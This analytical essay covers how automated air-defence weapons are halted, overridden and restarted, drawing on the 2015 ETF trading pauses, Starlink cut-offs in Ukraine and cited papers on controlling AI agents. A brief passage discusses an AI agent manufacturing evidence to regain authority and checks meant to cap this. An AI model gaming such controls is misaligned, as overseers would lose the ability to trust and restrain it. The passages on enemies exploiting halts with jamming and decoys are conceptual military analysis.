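In one recorded case, many narrow automatic halts took effect on American stock exchanges but the wide one did not. The narrow halt pauses trading in one security when its best quoted price stays at the edge of a permitted band for more than 15 seconds. The pause lasts at least five minutes and applies on every exchange (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). The wide halt stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7 per cent. Options exchanges stop too, according to a notice in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal.

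Share prices fell sharply around the 9:30 opening on Monday 24 August 2015. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500, was already down more than 5 per cent before the opening, according to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by staff at the SEC, the American markets regulator. The staff counted 1,278 trading pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, and 220 were in other securities. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

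The pauses also affected linked securities. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that options stopped trading when the fund they depended on paused. Those options also had longer periods without firm buying and selling prices, even after the analysis adjusted for the pauses. One of three funds that follow the S&P 500 paused twice, and between those pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its average. The gap in the other two funds was about six times its usual size. Because those two kept trading, investors could still buy the index through them, much as a battery in the ring can switch to the fusion node.

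The number of pauses also understates how much trading stopped, because nobody could trade at a price outside the permitted band, even without a formal pause. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) identified 768 securities whose best buying or selling price was outside the band for at least five minutes.

The market-wide halt was not triggered because the S&P 500 index fell by only 5.2 per cent, while SPY fell by 7.8 per cent. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and many shares opened late on the New York Stock Exchange. By 9:35 the exchange had opened only 38 per cent of its companies in the index, and the index used Friday's closing prices for the rest. The SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, concludes that this probably made the fall look smaller. An index calculated from live prices might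 well have fallen by the 7 per cent needed for a halt, since SPY's holdings lost 8 per cent on that basis.

The delayed openings had left the wide halt with out-of-date data. An automatic halt for a theater could fail the same way if it relied on each battery's reports and kept using the last normal report from any battery that had gone silent.

Some of the pauses got in the way of the recovery. SEC staff found that 60 per cent of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows, according to Nadig's *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (2015). Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that narrow price limits at NYSE Arca, one of the exchanges, slowed the rebound and may have caused further delays. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, argued that the pauses had worked but that the exchanges had not coordinated their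 rules for reopening. ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges, but the exchanges did change the rules. Under the amended plan, described in the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), a pause continues until the security's main exchange has reopened trading.

The analogy with a weapons network is weakest on whether one halt caused another. Gerig and Murphy found that the funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than the funds that moved least closely with it. Pauses were also more common in funds with the largest surges in trading and the largest drops in waiting orders. One wave of selling could therefore have paused many funds separately, as one bad software update could stop many batteries. Financial Advisor also reports that a fund following the Nasdaq 100 fell much further than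 the shares it held, although those shares had all opened on time.

Investors lost money that morning, but halting a military force could leave a city undefended. No enemy was trying to trigger the fund pauses. No one had to approve them either, so the case provides no evidence about how many people should have to approve a halt.

### Setting signatures by effective scope

If one order can stop much more or much less than it names, a tiered halt rule could base the number of signatures required on what would actually stop. For example, a rule based on labels might require one signature to halt a battery or a radar, and two to halt anything that serves the whole network. A rule based on effective scope might instead require one signature if up to three batteries would stop, and two if more would.

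| Order | Signatures by label | Batteries that would stop | Signatures by effective scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt battery 3 on a quiet night | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halt battery 3 in a wave of 96, if overloaded batteries shut down | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Halt one radar, node working | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halt one radar, node down | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Halt the node, all radars working | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The effective-scope rule works better for the fusion node. If the node were sending false tracks to all twelve batteries, someone would need to switch it off quickly, and doing so would not stop any battery. The label rule would require that person to find a colleague first.

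Requiring a second signature works less well for battery 3. If the battery began firing at an airliner in the middle of a raid, its operator would need that signature when she had the least time to get it. Halting the battery is dangerous because of the shutdown rule, which the designers could remove. Extra signatures would leave that dependency in place and slow down the person closest to the mistake.

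The main difficulty with the proposal is that it needs an accurate map of the dependencies. The ring has 27 data links: twelve from radars to batteries, three from radars to the node, and twelve from the node to batteries. If the map has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right about each link, it has a 76 per cent chance of being right about all of them. At 95 per cent per link, that falls to 25 per cent. A real theater would have thousands of links, many of them between services or allies that do not share their diagrams.

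Mistakes in the map can make a halt require too many signatures or too few. If the map omits a backup, halts look wider than they are, and officers lose time collecting signatures they do not need. If it shows a backup that does not work, a wide halt needs only one signature. For instance, batteries 1 to 4 might have an old software version that cannot read the node's tracks. One officer could then stop all four by halting their radar, and the map would still show them working.

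The map also changes during a battle, as units move, radars go down and crews connect equipment in ways nobody planned. Automated systems that hand tasks to one another would change it even faster. An enemy feeding a radar false tracks could exploit the rule by jamming the node, which would raise the number of signatures needed to halt that radar from one to two.

A computer could keep the map current from live reports, but officers would then depend on that computer to know whether an order was valid. They would need a fallback in case it failed, and the label rule is the obvious choice because anyone can apply it without a network.

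The force could use effective scope only to inform the officer, without changing how many signatures a halt requires. Her console could warn that halting a radar would probably stop four batteries and show how old the underlying data were. She could still go ahead alone, but she would be less likely to stop four batteries by accident. The force could require extra signatures for a short list of systems whose importance it had confirmed in advance, such as a relay that keeps a swarm connected.

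Exercises could supply much of that confirmation. A force could switch off one system at a time in training and record what else stopped, which would reveal links missing from the diagrams. This should quickly expose dependencies on data and orders. The ring's overload would appear only if the exercise simulated a large enough raid, and a radar's dependence on the guns around it would appear only if the exercise included an attack on the radar.

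## Whether partial halts leave gaps an enemy can use

One argument against letting junior officers halt weapons alone is that this authority weakens the defence. A captain who halts her own battery also reduces protection for everyone her neighbours help to defend, and the enemy can learn where cover is reduced and attack before it returns.

Each of the first three steps holds only in some circumstances. The conclusion also requires comparing a halt with leaving the battery running despite whatever fault made its captain want to stop it.

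### How much gets through

Suppose the enemy sends ten missiles at the segment between batteries 3 and 4. Each battery has its usual 0.8 chance of stopping each missile, independently of the other, so a missile gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. On average, 0.4 of the ten missiles get through with both batteries working, 2 with one halted, and all 10 with both halted. The chance that at least one missile reaches the city is 34 per cent with both working, 89 per cent with one halted, and 100 per cent with both halted.

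The next table applies the same calculation to the whole ring. It ignores the overload that a large raid would cause.

| Batteries halted | Uncovered segments | Missiles through, segment attacked at random | Missiles through, weakest segment attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 3 and 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Every other battery, six in all | 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
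| All twelve | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The number of halted batteries is a poor measure of the danger. If two neighboring batteries cover each segment of a defensive ring, halting two neighbors opens a gap, while halting six spread evenly around the ring leaves every segment with one working battery. A tiered rule based on the number of batteries would still rank the six halts as more serious.

If two batteries halted at random, there would be an 18 per cent chance that they were neighbours (12 of the 66 possible pairs). With three random halts, the chance that at least two were neighbours, leaving a hole, would rise to 49 per cent. Real halts would probably cluster more, because neighbouring batteries often share a radar and face the same attackers.

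Halting a faulty battery weakens the defense less than halting a working one. If a defect has cut battery 3's chance of stopping a missile from 0.8 to 0.2, an average of 1.6 missiles in ten already get through the segment it shares with battery 4, and halting battery 3 raises that to 2. The Patriot battery at Dhahran is the extreme case, since it was already providing no cover against Scuds. The first step of the argument is therefore strongest when the halt is a mistake and the battery was working properly.

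### People who still count on the cover

Halting the whole force exposes every unit, but it leaves none relying on cover that has gone. Under a partial halt, if two batteries stop and nobody tells the units they protect, an airfield behind the gap may keep its aircraft parked in the open, and a column of trucks may drive into the uncovered area. If a defence ministry halts every automated weapon and tells the whole force, the airfield can disperse its aircraft and the trucks can stay where they are. The force's attack drones stop too, so no unit advances beyond its protection.

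If the enemy knows which segment is weakest, the partial halt and the whole-force halt both let through all ten missiles. Any difference in casualties would then come from the warning everyone receives in a whole-force halt. But a commander can also warn the people behind a partial gap, and the eleven other segments would keep some or all of their cover. The whole-force halt is better only if nobody knows which units depend on the halted batteries, or if the enemy is halting too, as in a truce.

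### Finding the gap

The enemy's chance of learning about a gap depends on how the battery stops. If the battery switches off its radar, an enemy listening for radar signals can notice within minutes. A battery under cease fire keeps its radar running, so from outside it looks the same as a working battery until something flies at it.

An enemy can test for that with a few dozen decoys. A single decoy gets past two working batteries 4 per cent of the time and past one working battery 20 per cent of the time, but it always gets through a hole, where no battery is working. Suppose batteries 3 and 4 are both halted and the enemy sends 36 decoys, three at each of the twelve segments. All three get through the hole. The chance that all three get through at least one other segment is under 2 per cent.

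That assumes the batteries fire at decoys. If they recognise decoys and ignore them, every segment lets all three decoys through and the enemy learns nothing about the halt. Otherwise, a determined search will soon find the halted batteries. Concealing the halt is still worthwhile, because when batteries 3 and 4 are halted, an enemy that picks a segment at random gets an average of 1.5 missiles through the ring, while one that knows where to aim gets 10 through.

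### Provoking a halt

An enemy that causes a halt knows where the gap will be and roughly when it will open, so it does not need to search for it.

An enemy could use jamming to halt weapons that stop when they lose a signal. Under the HALO Act's rule on lost contact, it could prevent unmanned weapons from choosing new targets without shooting any down. It could also use decoys to exploit a crew's caution. If the enemy flew drones that transmitted airliners' identification codes towards batteries 3 and 4, and the batteries fired, their operators would see automated weapons attacking what looked like airliners and would be right to halt them. If the batteries held their fire, the enemy could put the same transmitters on its missiles.

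A false report, such as a fake plea from a friendly pilot, takes even less effort. But if each call can hold fire on only one target for a minute or two, the enemy would need a new call for each missile.

Provoked halts are more dangerous than random ones because the enemy chooses which batteries to provoke. Decoys sent at one segment will alarm the two batteries that cover it, and if both halt, they leave a gap there. Local jamming would also tend to affect neighbouring batteries together.

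Burak Oktenli, who argued in June for matching human approval to the stakes of each action, answers a version of this objection in a second article for the Modern War Institute. He uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions a weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input. When the evidence behind a permission fails, for example because the weapon no longer knows its position or can no longer see the target, he wants the permission to lapse immediately. The objection is that an enemy who knows this rule will jam continuously to create a sanctuary, an area where the weapons are not allowed to attack.

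Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving a weapon with full authority does not defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He proposes that the weapon lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. A drone that may no longer attack could still navigate, keep a track, relay data, move or return to a set area. A drone might still attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but need outside confirmation for others. He also wants a weapon to meet a stricter test before it regains a permission, because short bursts of jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

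The reply works well for the loitering munition in his main example, a drone that waits over an area for a target, because its side loses little if it keeps tracking and waits. It works less well for air defence, because a battery that tracks ten missiles without firing lets them all through. The proposal's separation by target class helps there.

Suppose the ten missiles aimed at the segment between batteries 3 and 4 are six ballistic missiles and four cruise missiles, and a fault has left both batteries unable to tell cruise missiles from airliners. If both batteries halt completely, all ten missiles get through. If they stop firing only at targets that could be aircraft, the four cruise missiles and an average of 0.24 ballistic missiles get through, or 4.24 in total. Weapons control status already allows a different setting for each type of target, so the partial halt would need no new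 doctrine. It does depend on correct classification, though, and the Patriot that killed a Navy pilot in April 2003 was firing at a false ballistic missile track.

Oktenli's article contains no tests. He asks testers to plot a weapon's permissions during a simulated electronic attack, which would show how easily an enemy could switch those permissions off. Until somebody does this, the sanctuary objection remains serious for any weapon that halts itself.

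### How long a gap lasts

A short halt is hard to exploit even if the enemy knows that halts happen. Suppose raids begin at random, four times a day on average. The chance that one begins during a halt is 0.4 per cent if the halt lasts 90 seconds, 15 per cent if it lasts an hour and 98 per cent if it lasts a day. An enemy that watches the defence will do better than chance, but it still needs weapons ready and time for them to arrive. An enemy that provokes the halt can launch its missiles beforehand, so keeping the halt short gives much less protection in that case.

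If the remaining units can move, they may close the gap while the halt continues. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, measured how long this takes in a computer simulation. In it, 34 drones arrange themselves into a picture of 34 positions, ranked by importance, with no central planner. Each drone claims a position and keeps repeating the claim to its neighbours by radio. The other drones can detect a loss only because the repeats stop. The claim then fades, and a drone in a less important position can move into the vacant one.

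Once the picture had formed, the simulation destroyed some of the drones without notifying the rest. In the main test it destroyed half of them at random, and one radio message in ten was lost. The table gives the median time to restore 90 per cent of the most important positions. The second row comes from a test in which a swarm with ten spare drones had to fill the gaps after losing a quarter of its drones. Times are in ticks, each one round of messages, decisions and movement. Horaira equates 100 ticks with 10 seconds, purely as an illustration.

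| Loss | Horaira's controller | Rival without a central planner | Central planner that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, no spares | 186 | 128 | 27 |
| A quarter, ten spares | 37 | 62 | 64 |

Horaira's controller succeeded within 400 ticks in 96 per cent of runs after the swarm lost half its members, but in only 71 per cent after it lost three-quarters. A competing controller that used the same fading claims but a simpler rule for choosing positions was faster and more reliable after the heavier losses.

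The swarm spent about 79 of the 186 ticks waiting for the dead drones' claims to fade. Announcing the halt would remove that wait and, if nothing else changed, cut the repair to about 107 ticks, or 11 seconds on Horaira's illustrative scale. Making claims fade faster would also shorten the repair, but the swarm would then treat more working drones as dead when messages were lost. A weapons network with the same setting might move its cover away from a battery that had only lost its radio.

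The experiment is weak evidence about defences because nobody in it was attacking, and the survivors restored the picture only at half its former density. Air defence batteries also cannot fly to a new position in seconds. Those in the twelve-battery ring do not move at all, so a gap lasts as long as the halt. The results that seem most likely to carry over are that nearby spares shorten the gap and that inferring a gap from silence is slow.

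### Four networks that partly went dark

The recorded cases concern communications and sensors more than weapons, and none involved a force choosing to stop a system it relied on.

| What went dark | Who stopped it | Halt or enemy action |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink over parts of Ukraine, about 30 September 2022 | The supplier, reportedly on its owner's order | Halt, imposed on the user |
| Sensors and remote guns on the Gaza border, 7 October 2023 | Hamas | Enemy action |
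| Starlink terminals in Russian hands, February 2026 | The supplier, at Ukraine's request | A halt that served as an attack |
| Satellite links on fast Ukrainian drones, October 2026 | The supplier's side, reportedly on White House orders | Halt, imposed on the user |

*Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Daily Asian Age, describes an order Elon Musk gave during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage from Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. They believed he feared that Ukrainian advances might provoke a Russian nuclear attack. Drones watching Russian forces went dark, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim.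 A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops therefore failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong with it, and Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted.

If the report is right, one person's order was enough to open a gap across a front. The Russians at Beryslav benefited without having to find the gap, because the Ukrainian advance stalled by itself. The troops who lost service did not know whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else, and Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon got few explanations.

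The cut-off of Russian users in February 2026 is better documented and gives the strongest evidence that an enemy can use such a gap. Russian units had obtained terminals through middlemen and were using them to guide drones. The Insider's *No connection* describes two stages in the response. By 31 January Ukraine had arranged for the service to block signals from terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. On 2 February its defence minister announced a whitelist that would let only registered terminals keep working. Accounts differ on the exact date the Russians lost service, probably because of these stages. OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, gives 5 February.

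*Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), from the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, reports that American military intelligence and the U.S. command in Europe judged that the loss of thousands of Starlink terminals had "temporarily yet significantly degraded" Russian capabilities. Ukraine retook about 400 square kilometres, its first net gain since 2023. According to The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026), Russia's defence ministry said that the disruption was limited, though pro-war bloggers with contacts at the front accused the leadership of misrepresenting the situation.

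A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint as *Ukraine is suddenly on the offensive, with help from Elon Musk*, shows most clearly how Ukraine used the gap. Russian commanders lost live video, so a sighting no longer brought repeated waves of drones. Ukraine sent small groups against rear positions, hoping that isolated Russian soldiers would mistake them for a larger breakthrough. Intercepted calls to abandon positions suggested that some did. Russian commanders told their soldiers that the connection would soon return, and the soldiers kept restarting their terminals, which helped the Ukrainians locate them. Similarly, an airfield would keep relying on the batteries protecting it if they were halted without notice.

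The gap shrank over the following weeks. Russian units laid cables and switched to shorter-range wireless and other satellite services, and Ukrainian troops estimated that the Russians had recovered about 60 per cent of their previous coordination. This figure is rough and comes from the opposing side, but it fits the argument by Kolomychenko (2026), made within weeks of the cut-off, that Starlink was not irreplaceable. The cut-off also does not explain all the ground gained, because the Ukrainian counteroffensive around Zaporizhzhia had already begun, and most of the retaken land was open fields and small villages.

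In October 2026 restrictions also disrupted Ukraine's drones, which use Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says the Ukrainian command reported on the morning of 14 October that drones were losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* dates the recovery about a day earlier and reports that troops had to cancel combat missions without warning. Meduza cites sources who attribute the restrictions to the Trump administration, then in a dispute with Ukraine's president, while The Record calls the cause unclear.

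A speed limit on Starlink terminals is a partial halt that cuts the link to fast drones but keeps it for command posts and slow trucks. Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, writes that these links have let Ukrainian drones hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front, so the limit affected the weapons that Ukraine could least easily replace. Axe (2026), in *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi*, warned a week later that the limit could help Russia retake 277 square kilometres north of Lyman, where the affected drones were holding the line. The reports from October do not describe a Russian attack timed to the restriction.

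Israel's defences on the Gaza border failed under attack, without anyone ordering a halt. Israel had lined the barrier with cameras, sensors and machine guns that soldiers fired from control rooms. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to attack the communications towers that carried the signals, along with some of the guns, according to Ronen Bergman and Patrick Kingsley of the New York Times in *How Israel's Feared Security Services Failed to Stop Hamas's Attack* (2023). Gunmen then crossed the barrier at many points. The article appeared three days after the attack and relied on unnamed Israeli officials, but the outline is not in serious dispute.

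Hamas made the gap itself, so it knew where to cross and could move at once. The case shows how quickly an attacker can use a hole in a remotely operated defence. It also slightly weakens the concern that an enemy will provoke halts, since an enemy able to destroy the links has less need to trick anyone into stopping the guns. It is not evidence for or against letting local officers halt them.

### Closing the gap

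A commander can arrange replacement cover before the halt takes effect. The ring has no reserve, so suppose the force adds a mobile battery that needs an hour to replace battery 3. If the captain halts battery 3 immediately, the two segments beside it are each covered by only one battery for an hour. If she waits for the replacement, cover never drops, but a suspect battery stays active for that hour. Waiting makes sense for planned maintenance or a vague suspicion, but not if battery 3 is firing at airliners.

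Advance notice helps only if a replacement exists. Ukraine announced its whitelist before it took effect, yet Ukrainian troops around Zaporizhzhia said the Russians were completely unprepared when their terminals stopped working.

Staggering helps when every battery has to stop, for example to install corrected software. Suppose each installation takes one round, and in every round the enemy fires ten missiles at one segment. The table shows the total number of missiles that get through, beyond the 0.4 per round that would get through anyway.

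| Order of installation | Rounds | Extra missiles through, segment attacked at random | Extra missiles through, weakest segment attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battery at a time | 12 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Every third battery | 3 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Every other battery | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Neighbouring pairs | 6 | 6.4 | 57.6 |
| All at once | 1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Against an enemy that attacks at random, the pace of the halt makes no difference as long as no two neighbours stop together. Against an enemy that always finds the weakest segment, halting one battery at a time lets through twice as many extra missiles as stopping everything at once, because it gives the enemy twelve opportunities. Halting every other battery does at least as well as any other method against either enemy. If the enemy has only one salvo, halting one battery at a time does equally well. Both methods then let through 1.6 extra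 missiles, compared with 9.6 for stopping everything at once.

Stopping six of the twelve batteries would be risky during a large raid, which could overload the other six, so a commander would want to do it on a quiet night. Stopping them in two groups also leaves half the force running with the fault while the other half is stopped. That is acceptable if a clock is slowly drifting, but not if the software is attacking airliners.

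Switching batteries to manual control leaves a smaller gap than halting them. Suppose a crew firing by hand stops a missile with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. If batteries 3 and 4 both switch to manual control, 2.5 of the ten missiles aimed at their segment get through on average, compared with all 10 under a full halt. If each crew could handle only four targets at once, the two crews might engage eight missiles between them, and an average of 6 would get through. Both probabilities are invented, but some fire is better than none unless the crews are looking at false tracks. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had the final decision and still accepted the software's mistake. Manual control therefore works much better against a fault in the software that decides when to fire than against a fault in the radar picture.

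A halt is easy to conceal if the battery keeps its radar on and its crew stays off the open radio. But friendly units will not know about the halt either, and will keep relying on the missing cover. A commander could tell only the units behind the gap, over encrypted links. That requires an accurate list of the units that depend on each battery, including neighbouring batteries. If battery 4's captain does not know that battery 3 has stopped, she may halt her own for a routine restart and leave the segment between them uncovered.

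## Adding up, overriding and ending halts

A tiered halt rule limits each halt separately, so several officers' small halts can add up to one that none of them may order alone. In the twelve-battery ring, suppose each captain may halt her own battery, but halting the whole network takes two senior signatures. If all twelve captains halt within the same ten minutes, the city has no air defence, though neither senior officer has signed.

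This could happen without a plot if the captains all saw the same false tracks or copied one another, as the gunners at Sicily copied their neighbours' fire.

### Capping local halts

The obvious remedy is a cap on how many batteries may be halted locally at one time. Doctrine already lets commanders limit planned outages. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual that defines hold fire and cease fire, the senior air defence commander sets alert states in coordination with the area air defence commander. These determine how ready crews and equipment must be, so the senior commander can decide how many batteries are down for maintenance or rest.

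For the ring, a cap might allow two batteries to be out of service at once, provided they are not neighbours, because losing two neighbours would leave a hole. The U.S. Army's short-range manual supports the condition about neighbours. It calls for positioning weapons for mutual support, which can include covering a neighbour that is out of action.

Suppose batteries 3 and 9 are down for maintenance when battery 6 starts firing at an airliner. The cap has been reached, so battery 6's captain must either let the attack continue or break the rule. Commanders can be held responsible for violations of the law of war that they knew about and failed to stop, so the cap could forbid what the law requires of her. The cap would also weaken a check on unlawful orders. If a general told the ring to attack civilian aircraft, only two captains could refuse by halting their batteries.

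A cap is also most likely to block a halt when the halt is justified. Suppose that on any night each captain has a 1 per cent chance of halting for a reason that affects only her battery. Suppose also that on one night in a thousand, a problem affecting the whole ring gives each captain a 50 per cent chance of halting. Three or more captains then halt by coincidence on about one night in 4,900, and because of a shared problem on about one night in 1,020. So when a third captain halts, there is an 83 per cent chance that the batteries share a problem.

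One reply to the objection is to apply the cap only to taking a unit out of service, never to stopping an engagement. Battery 6's captain could then hold fire on the airliner while her battery kept defending the city. This works well for a single mistake. But if the software keeps targeting airliners, she has to stop one engagement after another, and a battery that holds fire on every target protects the city no better than one that is out of service. If twelve captains did the same, the city would be as exposed as if all twelve batteries had stood down.

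The reply is stronger if the cap covers only planned outages. A captain who suspects a fault could then switch her battery to manual fire at any time, however many others had already done so. Even if all twelve switched, the crews would still stop some missiles, whereas a general cease fire would let them all through.

The third such switch could alert the brigade commander instead of being blocked. She would then decide whether to widen the halt, leave it alone or reverse it. She could not assume a software fault, because enemy deception could produce the same pattern. A captain could also falsely claim a fault to get a rest, so someone would have to review these halts afterwards.

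### Overriding a local halt

Two kinds of superior might want to restart a battery that its captain has halted. Under the Army's 2020 manual, Army commanders always keep command of air defence units, while the area air defence commander controls their fire. If the captain ordered a cease fire, the officer with authority over engagements could presumably order her to engage again. If she took the battery out of service because a launcher was unsafe, her Army superiors would normally decide whether to return it. The manual's definition of hold fire does not name anyone who may lift it.

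U.S. Air Force doctrine lets the area air defence commander delegate authority over fire control orders down to the tactical level, and a commander who delegates a power can ordinarily take it back. Under the Army's manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. If a captain's mistaken halt left a city undefended, the superior would therefore have to answer for it, which is a good reason to let her override the halt.

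But if she can do so freely, the captain's halt is little more than a request. The table compares this with two stricter rules, using 100 invented halts, of which 80 are sound and 20 mistaken. In the first row, a superior acting alone undoes a fifth of the sound halts and nine-tenths of the mistaken ones. The second row assumes that having to record a reason halves the number of sound halts she undoes, an effect nobody seems to have tested for weapons. The third assumes that a second person is as likely as the superior to undo each kind of halt but judges independently.

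| Override rule | Sound halts undone | Mistaken halts corrected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | 16 | 18 | None |
| Override with a recorded reason | 8 | 18 | Seconds |
| Override by two people | 3 | 16 | Minutes, if the second person is elsewhere |

Requiring two people to override a halt gives the best numerical results, but it would be awkward during a raid, when a mistaken halt does the most harm. Requiring a recorded reason adds almost no work, since the superior could speak it over the same circuit as the order. The record would also settle who was responsible if the battery then shot down an airliner.

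*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in high-risk work, contains a rule of this kind, under which passing a problem up to a superior does not clear it. A qualified reviewer must resolve the problem or take over authority under a recorded policy, and the record includes the reviewer, the outcome, the version of the rule and the reason. Even after the reviewer approves, the agent must pass every applicable check again before it acts. If this rule applied to battery 3, a general's order to resume would not by itself make the identification system trustworthy.

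When a general orders a crewed battery to resume firing, the order passes through a captain, who must refuse it if it is clearly unlawful. If the battery is automated and the general can restart its software from her headquarters, nobody at the battery has a chance to refuse, and the recorded reason does not solve that problem. Restarting should therefore require someone at the battery to act. If the captain wrongly refused, the general could relieve her and give the order to the next officer, though that would take time during an attack.

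Frequent overrides would probably change how captains behave. A captain who expected her superiors to undo a cease fire within seconds might cut the power instead, despite the risk to missiles in flight.

### Stopping at once and recovering slowly

Burak Oktenli's August article, published by the Modern War Institute, proposed that a weapon's permissions lapse when the evidence for them fails, but it is mainly about how those permissions should return. His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Permissions contract as soon as a mandatory condition fails, but restoring them requires lasting evidence, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator or some combination.

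The rule is meant to prevent what he calls permission flapping, in which a weapon repeatedly gains and loses permission to fire. Suppose a battery may fire automatically only while its identification system scores at least 90 out of 100, and the scores over twelve seconds are 93, 88, 91, 89, 92, 87, 91, 92, 93, 94, 92 and 93. With a simple threshold, permission changes six times. If the battery loses permission at the first score below 90 but regains it only after five scores in a row of at least 90, permission changes twice, at the second and eleventh seconds. Engineers call this kind of lag hysteresis, and it keeps a thermostat from switching a boiler on and off every few seconds.

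Oktenli would have designers state the conditions under which a weapon may perform each function, such as navigating, tracking or firing, with separate conditions for losing and regaining each permission. A regained permission would depend on the evidence used to restore it, so a change in the target track or the software version would cancel it. Testers would attack the recovery process, for instance with pulses of jamming, to see whether it let the weapon resume too early. He does not propose one recovery time for every weapon, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

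Longer recovery periods prevent flapping, but they also let an enemy keep the battery's automatic fire switched off with less jamming, an effect his article does not work out. Under the five-second rule, an enemy that jams for one second in every five never allows five good scores in a row, so it keeps automatic fire off while transmitting only a fifth of the time. If permission returned after a single good score, the same jamming would stop the battery for only a fifth of the time. With a one-minute recovery period, one second of jamming a minute would be enough to keep automatic fire off.

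Two features of Oktenli's proposal reduce this drawback. The weapon loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so jamming that confuses aircraft identification need not stop it from firing at ballistic missiles. Fresh operator input can also count towards recovery, so a person who has checked the targets another way could end the wait early. The recovery period would then mainly restrain the software when it was acting alone.

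An enemy can also fake the evidence for recovery. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that change during use, accepts that an agent may be able to manufacture the evidence that earns it more authority. It proposes a fixed ceiling that no evidence can raise, which limits the damage even if the test for restoring authority is completely compromised. For an air defence battery, the ceiling might let the software restore its own permission to fire at ballistic missiles but leave anything that could be an aircraft to a person. Serious errors would still be possible, because a ballistic missile track can be false, as one was in 2003.

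### Should restarting need more signatures than halting?

Oktenli's principle covers a weapon's own permissions. Extending it to people suggests that restarting a weapon should require more signatures than halting it. The case is strong for attack drones, because waiting usually does little harm and a mistaken restart can kill people.

It is weaker for air defence. Suppose someone has wrongly halted a whole theater's batteries, and the three officers who can restart them each take a random time to answer, averaging ten minutes, as in the earlier example. If there are four raids a day on average, the chance that a raid begins before the restart is 0.9 per cent if one signature is enough, 2.3 per cent if two are needed and 5 per cent if all three are. The risk would be much higher if the enemy had provoked the halt.

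The Army's 2020 manual has a similarly asymmetric rule, which lets subordinate air defence commanders raise the warning of air attack in their own region or sector but not lower it below the theater's baseline. This could be read as support for letting a captain halt her battery but not restart it. It could equally be read as support for letting her restart it but not halt it, because raising a warning makes a defence readier for attack, while halting a battery makes it less ready.

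Requiring more signatures to restart at every tier would therefore be a mistake. At the lowest tier it would discourage halts, since a captain who needed two colleagues to sign before resuming might hesitate to stop. At the highest tier it would prolong the halts that leave the most people exposed.

It makes more sense to ask for better evidence and restart in stages. A brigade commander who had corrected a fault in all twelve batteries could return every other battery to automatic mode, watch how those six behaved, and then return the rest. If the correction had failed, the fault would recur in six batteries instead of twelve.

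### When a halt order cannot reach a unit

A battery that has lost contact can either carry on or stop by default, and both options have serious drawbacks. Army doctrine favours carrying on under the last orders, and the 2020 manual makes the unit's commander responsible for its "actions or inactions". Andrew Metrick, an analyst quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, warned that an operational concept will collapse if its units must contact a command post for permission to fire.

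*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes the opposite risk. If conditions keep changing and a system does not recheck its authority when it acts, it will eventually act on authority that is no longer valid. The paper proposes that the system halt, or narrow what it does, until it can re-establish its authority. In his June article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli similarly proposes that a weapon abort high-stakes actions if approval does not arrive within a set time.

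Suppose that in a war, a raid follows ten of every twenty communications blackouts, and a needed halt fails to get through in one of the twenty. If the batteries carry on by default, a faulty battery keeps firing in one blackout, whereas if they stop, the city is undefended in ten raids. Carrying on is better unless the faulty battery does more harm than ten undefended raids. In peacetime, when blackouts rarely precede raids and many airliners are flying, stopping could easily be better.

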